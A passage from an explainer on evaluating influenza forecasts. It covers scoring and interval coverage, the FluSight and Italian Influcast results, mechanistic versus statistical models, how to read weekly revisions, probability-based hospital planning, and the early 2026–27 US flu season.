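The model's relative WIS is 22/105, or 0.21. A value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline. Real models often skip weeks, so evaluators compare each pair of models on the forecasts both models made, average the ratios, and rescale the results so that the baseline scores 1.

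The baseline, a no-change forecast, is easy to beat while cases are growing and much harder to beat near the peak. In the 2% city, the counts for weeks 8, 9 and 10 are about 555, 620 and 560, so a baseline forecast made after week 8 is off by about 65 cases the next week and about 5 the week after. A model's score relative to the baseline can therefore get worse around the peak even if the model's own errors don't grow.

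Coverage is the share of observed counts that fall inside a forecast interval. If 90% intervals contain only 60% of the counts, the forecaster is overconfident. The width of the intervals matters too, since an interval from zero to a million would contain every count but be too wide to be useful.

### The date and size of the peak

In the 2006–14 Melbourne study, Moss and colleagues could predict, four to six weeks ahead, the date of a clear peak to within ten days. The true dates spanned about ten weeks, from mid-June to late August, so the same guess every year would often have missed.

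The size of the peak was harder to predict. Forecasts were within a third of the true size up to five weeks ahead in 2006 and 2012, but only one or two weeks ahead in 2008 and 2013. The peaks ranged from 390 cases per 100,000 GP visits in 2011 to 3,229 in 2007.

Of the nine seasons, 2010 and 2011 had no obvious peak to predict, and 2014 had a misleading smaller peak before the main one. A forecaster in May does not know which kind of season is coming, so four to six weeks is optimistic for live use.

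The live forecasts that Moss and colleagues made in 2016 are better evidence. The range of predicted peak dates narrowed five to eight weeks before the peak. In the last five weeks, the predictions were within a week of the actual peak in Brisbane, the Gold Coast and Toowoomba, and within two weeks in Sydney. Melbourne was the exception because so many of its cases were reported late.

Two weeks before the peak, the forecasts of its size were accurate in Brisbane and the Gold Coast but too low in Sydney, Toowoomba and Melbourne. Based on their earlier studies, Moss and colleagues expect good predictions of peak size only two or three weeks ahead, which gives hospitals little time to find more staff.

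These lead times are all measured back from the true peak, but when a forecast is made, its user knows only the predicted peak date. When the six filters tested on 115 US cities predicted a peak one to four weeks away, they were right to within a week only about half the time.

### The next four weeks

The CDC's FluSight challenges have the longest record of short-term forecasts. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* summarises the seasons from 2013–14 to 2017–18. Forecasts were less accurate with each additional week ahead, and also around the peak. Forecasts of the peak itself generally improved as it approached.

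In national forecasts for the 2015–16 US influenza season, nine of the 14 submitted models beat the historical average for the time of year at one week ahead. Seven beat it at two weeks, six at three weeks and three at four weeks, according to *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*. Nine models beat the historical average for the size of the peak, and six beat it for the date of the peak.

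FluSight also combines the different teams' forecasts into an ensemble by taking the median of the models' predictions. (The members of an ensemble Kalman filter, by contrast, are simulations from one model.) Mathis and colleagues found that the FluSight ensemble ranked second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23. In 2022–23, its 95% intervals contained 86% of the observed hospital admissions one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead.

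In some weeks, coverage was far below those averages. Admissions rose steeply in the autumn of 2022, and in one week of late November only 29% of the states' and territories' counts fell inside the one-week-ahead 95% intervals. Coverage of the four-week-ahead intervals fell to 15% in their worst week. Only one model kept its coverage above 80% from October to January, and it had submitted too few forecasts to qualify for the main evaluation.

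Part of the problem comes from combining models. Suppose three models all forecast a peak of 600 admissions but disagree about the week:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 600 | 300 | 150 |
| Model B | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| Model C | 150 | 300 | 600 |
| Median | 300 | 300 | 300 |

An ensemble may forecast no sharp peak even when every model in it forecasts one. Mathis and colleagues note that ensembles tend to predict too little activity when cases are rising steeply and too much when they are falling steeply, especially if the timing of the peak is uncertain.

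CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers 39 models that submitted at least 75% of the requested forecasts in the most recent season. The ensemble ranked seventh and was one of only 12 models that consistently beat the no-change baseline in all jurisdictions.

National admissions began to rise in mid-November 2025 and peaked at over 40,000 in the week ending December 27. The ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals missed both the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. An ensemble can have a good average score over a season that runs until May and still miss the few weeks when hospitals most need a forecast.

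### Influcast and SIR-INN in Italy

Influcast is an Italian project similar to FluSight. In 2023–24, its first season, five teams used eight models to forecast flu-like illness up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts came out on Wednesdays, after the first of the four weeks had ended, so the fourth week ended only about two and a half weeks after publication.

Rama and colleagues later ran SIR-INN on the same season and compared it with the Influcast models, ordered here by relative WIS:

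| Model | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic-1 | 0.54 | 75% | 89% |
| Ensemble | 0.57 | 51% | 80% |
| Mechanistic-3 | 0.58 | 47% | 70% |
| Mechanistic-4 | 0.73 | 16% | 37% |
| Statistical-2 | 0.85 | 11% | 31% |
| SIR-INN | 0.98 | 11% | 39% |
| No-change baseline | 1.00 | 49% | 66% |
| Semi-mechanistic-2 | 1.04 | 19% | 30% |
| Statistical-1 | 1.09 | 17% | 43% |
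| Mechanistic-2 | 1.64 | 4% | 49% |
| Semi-mechanistic-1 | 2.14 | 6% | 27% |

Fiandrino and colleagues found that the ensemble's median WIS rose from 0.33 one week ahead to 1.18 four weeks ahead. The baseline got worse at a similar rate, so the ensemble kept its advantage. Like most of the individual models, the ensemble did less well against the baseline in weeks 49 and 50, just before the national peak. Fiandrino and colleagues suggest this is because that part of the season is the most uncertain and because the curve flattens near the peak, which suits the baseline's no-change forecast.

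SIR-INN did better in a direct comparison with the baseline at the national level. Its WIS was 14% lower in 2023–24 (1.63 against 1.90) and 20% lower in 2024–25 (1.36 against 1.71). The 0.98 in the table comes from a different calculation, which compares SIR-INN with each of the other models in turn. On either measure, SIR-INN is a modest improvement on assuming no change.

The model's prediction intervals were far too narrow. In 2023–24, only 39% of observations fell inside the 90% intervals, a lower share than for the baseline. Coverage rose to 58% in 2024–25, still well below 90%. Rama and colleagues acknowledge that the model is repeatedly overconfident, though less so around the peak.

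The noise assumption probably explains much of this. Rama and colleagues convert the reported rate into cases per million people and assume this count follows a Poisson distribution, which allows only the scatter expected from chance. At 10 cases per 1,000 people, the converted count is 10,000 and its standard deviation is 100, or 1%. The setting that worked best in Melbourne allowed over 30%. Fitting a model with an assumed error of 1% will rule out many parameter values that are still plausible, so its forecasts will be too narrow.

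The errors also varied with the phase of the epidemic. In 2023–24, SIR-INN's forecasts were too low in the first weeks, fairly good around and just after the peak, and then too low again as the epidemic faded more slowly than the SIR curve predicted. The following season, the rise in cases paused around the end of December before continuing to the main peak. The forecast from week 50 missed this later rise.

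Rama and colleagues also tried forecasting ten weeks ahead. The 90% interval of the forecast made two weeks before the 2023–24 peak contained all ten observations that followed. However, forecasts made around that time consistently put the peak too late, by up to four weeks.

### Why some seasons may be easier to forecast

A model's score can improve from one year to the next because the season was easier. White and León (2026), in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, tried to measure this from the data alone, without using a forecasting model. They split each season's curve into regular waves of different frequencies and calculated

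$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{-\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} f(\omega)\,\ln f(\omega)\,d\omega}{\ln 2\pi}$$

where $f(\omega)$ is the share of the curve's variation at frequency $\omega$. If the variation is spread evenly over all frequencies, as in random noise, forecastability $\Omega$ is 0%. If it is all at one frequency, $\Omega$ is close to 100%.

For influenza hospital admissions in California, forecastability ranged from 19.5% in 2021–22 to 41.6% in 2017–18. It was generally higher in seasons with higher peaks, and peak size accounted for about 81% of the variation. Because the measure ignores the scale of the counts, White and León suspect that it reflects the shape of the season, and that seasons with a single sharp peak score well. The two seasons on either side of the 2009 pandemic scored lower than their size would suggest.

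White and León had archived forecasts for only two seasons, 2022–23 and 2023–24, and compared forecastability with accuracy across US states within each season. Their study therefore doesn't show that severe seasons are easier to forecast. In both seasons, the influenza ensemble's relative WIS was about 0.01 lower for every additional percentage point of forecastability, so a state at 30% would be expected to score about 0.2 better than one at 10%. Larger states tended to have smoother curves and higher forecastability, so larger counts may explain much of this relationship.

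White and León acknowledge that the link with high peaks is hard to reconcile with the evidence that forecasts fail during rapid change. A sharp peak may look regular once the whole curve is known, yet still surprise forecasters during the rise. Their measure needs data from the complete season, so a forecaster can't use it in December to decide how far to trust a forecast. It is also sensitive to whether the data are daily or weekly. For now, it is probably most useful for comparing scores from different years.

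### Mechanistic and statistical models

A mechanistic model has an advantage at the peak because its susceptible group runs down, which forces the curve to turn, whereas a simple extrapolation keeps rising. In the 2% city, the count rises from 145 in week 5 to 255 in week 6. Extrapolating at that growth rate gives about 450 for week 7, which is 11% above the true count, and about 2,440 for week 10, which is more than four times the true count of 560.

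A good statistical model can learn from past seasons that epidemics peak and then decline, and roughly when, so it doesn't simply extrapolate the current trend. An SIR model forecasts the peak correctly only if it has the right reportable pool, which can't be determined from early counts. Both kinds of model therefore need information beyond the current season's early counts to forecast the peak.

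Kandula, Yamana and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness*, compared mechanistic and statistical forecasts during the 2016–17 US season. Their mechanistic system was an SEIR model with waning immunity and an ensemble filter. Their statistical system combined the curves of past outbreaks that most resembled the current season. A third method, which combined six mechanistic and two statistical systems weighted by past performance, was the most accurate overall. They also note that statistical models tend to lose their advantage when a season is unusual, as one would expect of a method based on past outbreaks.

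The team had to adjust the mechanistic models by hand that year too. In some regions with large outbreaks, the models ran out of susceptible people while cases were still rising, so the team added more. Such adjustments improved the forecasts, so the scores partly measure the modellers' judgement.

The broadest comparison, *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026), covers ten seasons. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones between 2014–15 and 2019–20, when the target was flu-like illness. The three types did not differ consistently in the four later seasons, when the target was hospital admissions. Ensembles did better overall than any single type.

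Accuracy varies widely among models of the same type. In 2022–23, mechanistic models ranked first, third and last of the 18 models that Mathis and colleagues scored. A statistical model, CMU-TimeSeries, was the only one to beat the ensemble in both seasons they studied. In Italy, mechanistic models took two of the top three places and one of the bottom two. Fiandrino and colleagues warn against drawing a firm conclusion from eight models and one season, since the models also differed in their data and in how the teams estimated parameters.

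A team's experience may matter as much as the type of model it uses. Hines and colleagues found that teams tended to be more accurate the longer they had taken part, although the link was statistically significant in only four seasons. In 2015–16, the seven models from returning teams were significantly more accurate than the seven from newcomers.

At short range, there is little reason to prefer a compartmental model for its structure alone, because next week's count depends mostly on the current level and growth rate, which a statistical model can estimate just as well. The case for compartmental models is stronger for forecasting the peak and for longer horizons, but it has had fewer direct tests. Influcast and the recent FluSight evaluations score forecasts only up to four weeks ahead. The French system beat two statistical models, but its best version also used data from past seasons,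 so its success can't be credited to the SIR equations alone.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of fixing the infection-specific parameters. Rama and colleagues re-estimate the recovery rate every week. Kandula and colleagues start with latent periods of 1 to 5 days and infectious periods of 2 to 12 days, and let the filter adjust both. Andronico and colleagues fix the infectious period in all their mechanistic models, so their comparison can't show whether fixing it helped.

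A proper test would run the same model on the same data twice, once with the infectious period fixed and once with it estimated, and score both versions over many seasons. It would have to score forecasts of peak size, because a wrong infectious period hardly affects the early counts and a test of short-range forecasts alone could easily find no difference.

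## How to read a forecast that changes every week

A weekly forecast is more informative at some points in the season than at others. Before looking at the numbers, readers should check whether cases are flat, growing, levelling off or falling.

### What to take from it at each stage

Until cases are clearly growing, the forecast mostly reflects the prior. Users can check this by asking the forecaster for the same chart made without the current season's data. If the two charts look alike, the forecast is a summary of past seasons. It may help a hospital set its winter budget, but it is not a reason to change a budget already set.

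Once cases have grown steadily for several weeks, the forecast for the next week or two is informative. The forecast peak week may also be worth planning around, but the forecast peak height is not, because early counts barely depend on the size of the reportable pool. A journalist who wants one number at this stage is better off using the forecast of next week's count.

The public may have little time to use forecasts before an epidemic peaks. In the 2025–26 season, CDC first published its forecasts on December 12, about two weeks before US hospital admissions peaked.

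Forecasts made near the peak often get its timing wrong. Some keep rising after cases have started to fall, and others show a decline too soon. One lower count is weak evidence that the peak has passed, because late reports produce the same dip. A planner can ask for the probability that next week's count will be lower than this week's, which is more useful at this stage than the median forecast.

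Forecasting gets easier after the peak, when fewer people are susceptible and cases usually decline fairly smoothly. The main risk is a second rise caused by another subtype.

### What a prediction interval leaves out

A 90% prediction interval should contain the future count nine times out of ten if the model and its assumptions hold. It normally allows for scatter in the counts and for the range of parameter values that fit the data, but it doesn't allow for errors in anything the forecaster has fixed.

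A forecaster who fixes the infectious period at 2.6 days will publish an interval that does not account for the higher peak implied by 4 days. Fixing the observation probability likewise leaves uncertainty about its value out of the interval. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) describes forecasts as "conditional extrapolations" and warns that they can look misleadingly certain when the data are biased or late.

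Suppose there is a 75% chance that the assumptions are right. If they are, the interval contains the count 90% of the time, and if they are wrong, it does so only 30% of the time. The overall chance is

$$0.75 \times 0.90 + 0.25 \times 0.30 = 0.75$$

so the 90% interval really works as a 75% interval. Nobody knows these inputs precisely, which makes past coverage a better guide. In 2022–23, for example, a user would have done better to treat the FluSight ensemble's four-week-ahead 95% intervals as 80% intervals.

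The stated probability also applies to each week separately. If a chart shows a 90% band over ten weeks, the chance that all ten counts fall inside it is less than 90%. If the errors were independent, it would be 35%, but errors in neighbouring weeks tend to go in the same direction, so the true figure is probably between 35% and 90%.

### Ordinary narrowing and a jump

To judge a revision, a reader has to compare forecasts of the same week. The table shows invented forecasts of a region's hospital admissions in the week ending February 6. The last two rows are alternative versions of the January 22 forecast.

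| Date of forecast | Median | 90% interval | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 8 | 600 | 270–930 | 200 |
| January 15 | 650 | 400–900 | 150 |
| January 22, ordinary update | 610 | 445–775 | 100 |
| January 22, jump | 1,050 | 850–1,250 | 120 |

In the ordinary update, the median moves a little and the new, narrower interval lies inside the old one. In the jump, the median moves outside the interval published a week earlier. On January 15 the forecaster gave admissions of 1,050 or more a chance of about 0.4%, and a week later gave the same outcome a chance of 50%.

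There is a simple formula for how large a revision should be. If the model is right, the uncertainty in the old forecast has two parts: what the forecaster will learn in the coming week, and what will remain unknown after that. For roughly bell-shaped forecasts, the typical size of the revision is therefore

$$\sigma_{\text{revision}} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2 - \sigma_{\text{new}}^2}$$

Between January 8 and 15, the typical revision is $\sqrt{200^2 - 150^2}$, or about 130 admissions, and the median moved by 50. In the ordinary update of January 22, the typical revision is about 110 and the median moved by 40. In the jump, the typical revision is 90, but the median moved by 400, more than four times as far.

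Chance is a poor explanation for a revision that large. Something in the January 15 forecast was probably wrong, such as the observation probability, the latest counts or the assumption that people's behaviour would stay the same, but we can't tell which from the size of the jump. The new interval is also somewhat suspect because it is narrower than the old one, even though a forecaster who has just discovered a wrong assumption has good reason to be less certain.

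Small revisions can also be a warning if they all go the same way. A forecaster who expects next week's revision to be upward should already have raised the forecast. With a sound model, upward and downward revisions should be about equally common, and the chance of six in a row in the same direction is about 3%.

### When a miss counts against the model

A revision does not by itself show that the earlier forecast was bad. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* gives an example in which the peak has a 10% chance of falling in week 1, 70% in week 2 and 20% in week 3. If new data point to week 3, the forecaster should change the forecast. The earlier forecast may still have been sound, since outcomes with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

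The fair test of each forecast is to compare it with the final count, because a change from one forecast to the next shows only that the forecaster learned something or that the health department corrected its data.

Any single miss could be the one in ten expected to fall outside a 90% interval, but a forecaster can't excuse every miss this way. If the forecasts are sound, about half of the final counts should fall above the median forecast, and the chance that at least nine out of ten do is about 1%. A forecaster with that record has a biased model, even if every count was inside its 90% interval.

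One-week-ahead forecasts are best for this check. Successive four-week-ahead forecasts cover many of the same weeks, so one surprise can make several of them wrong, and four misses may provide little more evidence than one.

### Using probabilities to plan staff and beds

A hospital usually needs to know how likely it is to run out of beds or nurses, rather than the most likely number of patients.

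Suppose a hospital can admit 100 influenza patients a week without opening an extra ward. Opening the ward costs $50,000. If more than 100 patients come and the ward is closed, the hospital loses $250,000 through emergency staffing and cancelled operations. On average, opening the ward is worthwhile if the probability of more than 100 admissions is above

$$\frac{50{,}000}{250{,}000} = 20\%$$

The forecast has a median of 80 admissions and a 90% interval of 50 to 128. If it is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the probability of more than 100 admissions is about 22%, which is just enough to justify opening the ward. A planner who looks only at the median would see 20 spare places and leave the ward closed.

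A week later, the median is 76 and the interval is 57 to 101. The median has hardly moved, but the probability of more than 100 admissions has fallen to about 6%, so the ward should stay closed. The planner would therefore benefit from waiting if a week's notice is enough to open the ward, or from booking staff on terms that allow cancellation.

Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, propose scoring forecasts by the size of error that a user can absorb. Their basic score for a forecast $x$ and an outcome $y$ is

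$$\min\left(\frac{|x-y|}{\delta},\ 1\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the largest error the user can put right in time. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means the forecast was useless for that purpose. If a hospital can add or remove three beds a day, $\delta$ is 21 for a forecast seven days ahead and 6 for a forecast two days ahead. An error of 14 beds scores 0.67 in the first case and 1 in the second.

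Forecasts of COVID-19 bed occupancy in 42 Maryland hospitals between July 2021 and July 2022 were evaluated with an interval version of the score. The 14-day forecasts had wider intervals than the 2-day ones but generally scored better, because hospitals had more time to correct a mistake. During the Omicron wave, errors much more often exceeded what the hospitals could absorb. The result assumes, rather generously, that a hospital can keep changing its capacity at its average daily rate for as long as it needs to.

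Hospitals must also plan for COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which fill the same beds. *Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts* (2026) recommends reconciling forecasts for each virus with forecasts of the total, and linking both to thresholds such as expected bed demand and staffing triggers. Adding the upper ends of three separate intervals would usually overstate the need for beds, because the three viruses are unlikely to all reach their worst cases in the same week.

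### What users have asked for

*Assessing the Use of Influenza Forecasts and Epidemiological Modeling* (Doms, Kramer and Shaman, 2018) reports a 2015 survey of US public health practitioners. Of the 39 who replied, 64% knew that influenza forecasts existed and 46% used some kind of model in their work. Only eight (21%) communicated directly with modellers, and an overwhelming majority wanted better communication. These percentages are rough because so few people replied, and those interested in models were probably more likely to answer.

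*Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* reports on a larger survey of 143 people from 46 countries who were involved in COVID-19 policy discussions, along with 13 interviews. Forecasters most often communicated the projected effect of interventions (65%), the epidemic peak (64%) and prevalence (62%). Early case counts provide little information about the first two.

Of the users surveyed in high-income countries, 72% valued an explicit presentation of uncertainty, compared with 34% in lower-middle-income countries and 23% in low-income countries. In the two lower-income groups, 47% said that their colleagues didn't understand the modelling methods, compared with 3% in high-income countries. This may explain part of the difference, since an interval is of little use to someone who doesn't know what it represents. The interviews suggested that credibility depended on personal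 trust, relationships between institutions and local relevance, as well as on statistical quality.

A forecaster could meet several of these needs by replacing the fan-shaped chart with a sentence such as "There is a one in five chance that the hospital will need more than 100 beds next week." The sentence still expresses the uncertainty and is easier to act on than the chart.

### Forecasts that change behaviour

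A forecast can turn out wrong because people act on it. Suppose a forecaster in the example city warns of a peak of 620 reports a week, and people respond by reducing their contacts by 5% from the start of the season. The effective reproduction number then falls from 1.26 to about 1.20, and the peak falls to about 390. The forecast would look more than 50% too high, although it was right about what would have happened without the warning.

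A publicized warning can also raise case counts by sending more people to their doctors. Reported cases can then rise while infections fall, and the forecast may seem to come true.

Kucharski points out that seasonal influenza doesn't generally trigger large policy responses during an outbreak, with exceptions such as school closures in Hong Kong. This makes it one of the easier infections to forecast. He also warns against circular forecasts, in which the modeller assumes that people will keep an epidemic under control and therefore never predicts a bad outcome. Officials may then do nothing because the forecast looks mild.

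When a decision could change the epidemic, officials need a projection for each option. Moss's *Commentary on “Transparent modeling of influenza incidence”* gives the example of compulsory face masks, for which officials would need one prediction with most people wearing masks and another without. Each projection also needs an assumption about how the measure would affect transmission.

Forecasters should not blame every missed forecast on changes in behaviour. If people became more cautious after a warning, that can explain why cases were lower than forecast, but not why they were higher, unless more people also got tested. A forecaster who offers this explanation should have evidence for it, such as a survey showing that people had fewer contacts or a rise in vaccinations.

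### What forecasters should publish

Users can make these checks only if old forecasts remain available. Forecasters should keep every dated version, along with the data available that day. Without those data, nobody can tell whether a forecast failed because of the model or because a third of the cases had not yet been reported.

Each update should also state which parameters or assumptions the forecaster changed by hand, and why. A note for the example city might read: "We have raised the observation probability from 2% to 4% because laboratories report twice as many tests. This raises the forecast peak from 620 to 1,240 reports a week and delays it by about a week. Our estimate of growth has not changed." A hospital planner could tell from this note that the higher peak doesn't necessarily mean more patients.

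Forecast reports should also briefly explain routine changes, especially if an estimate such as the infectious period has drifted to an implausible value. Moss argues that officials should be able to justify a decision with "the model said so, because …", and that nobody should use an unexplainable model for decisions that require justification.

The current forecast should appear alongside the scores of past forecasts, including how often their intervals contained the observed value, both on average and at each stage of the season. According to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*, officials need to know how forecasters made a forecast, how to interpret it and how well earlier ones performed. CDC already provides some of this on its website, which has an archive of previous FluSight forecasts and a page of season evaluations.

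### The US season of 2026–27 in early December

The 2026–27 influenza season started early in the United States. In mid-November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Outbreak Outlook* that 11.3% of tests were positive, compared with less than 2% in the same week of 2025. Hospital admissions had risen for 13 weeks in a row.

In the week ending November 28, covered by CDC's December 4 update, 30 states had high or very high levels of flu-like illness, up from 17 a week earlier, according to Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026). CIDRAP's *Flu season is ramping up, just in time for the holidays* gives the previous week's figure as 11 states. It also reports that in a week the share of positive tests rose from 11.8% to 16.9% and hospital admissions rose from 3.5 to 5.5 per 100,000 people.

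In November, CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) included these forecasts of national hospital admissions:

| Published | Latest surveillance week ended | Forecast for week ending | Forecast admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 13 | November 7 | November 28 | 8,300–34,400 |
| November 20 | November 14 | December 5 | 9,200–36,100 |
| November 30 | November 21 | December 12 | 10,900–41,400 |

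Each report's range is for a later week than the last, and admissions were growing, so the rise in the ranges doesn't show that CDC revised its forecast upward. To find out whether the forecast for December 5 changed, a reader would need the next report's range for that same week.

Hospitals reported 17,955 admissions for the week ending November 28, according to Endemicity's *Influenza* (2026), a website that uses CDC data. That count is within the range published on November 13, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the top of the range was four times the bottom, and a forecast of no change from early November would also have been within it. CDC's key points also don't include the probability that the count will fall within each range, so a reader can't tell how often to expect a miss.

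The November 30 range is similarly wide. Its lower end is well below the number of admissions already reported for November 28, and its upper end is about the size of the previous season's peak. A hospital could not choose a staffing level from this range alone. CDC did say that national admissions would likely increase, and according to CIDRAP, the December 4 update extended the forecast increase to December 19.

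The current growth rate is uncertain. Admissions rose by 75% in the three weeks to November 28, an average of about 20% a week, but by more than 50% in the last week. Thanksgiving was on November 26, so people infected at holiday gatherings are unlikely to have been admitted by November 28. All the figures are preliminary, and late reports may change them.

The early start does not determine the size of the peak, because the same early counts could come from an ordinary season that began sooner or from a larger one. CDC also cautions that early activity doesn't necessarily lead to a higher peak or greater severity. It has classified the season's severity as low so far, but that can change as activity rises.

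Activity was also high this early in the 2022–23 season, when 14.7% of tests were positive around Thanksgiving (Gibbs, 2026, *Map shows where flu cases are surging ahead of Thanksgiving*). The coverage of the FluSight ensemble's intervals fell sharply that same autumn.

The susceptible fraction is unknown as well. Nearly all the influenza A viruses that laboratories subtyped in the week ending November 21 were H1N1. Most illnesses so far have come from a version with mutations that might help it evade immunity, according to ABC News' *Flu is surging across the US, fueled by shopping and holiday gatherings* (2026). If the mutations do this, more people are susceptible. But 37% of adults had been vaccinated by the end of October, up from 32% a year earlier. CDC found in laboratory tests that most of the recent H1N1 viruses were similar to the vaccine virus, although it had not yet published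 estimates of how well the vaccine was working in the population. It also said it could not predict which viruses would predominate over the season, so a later wave of H3N2 or influenza B remains possible.
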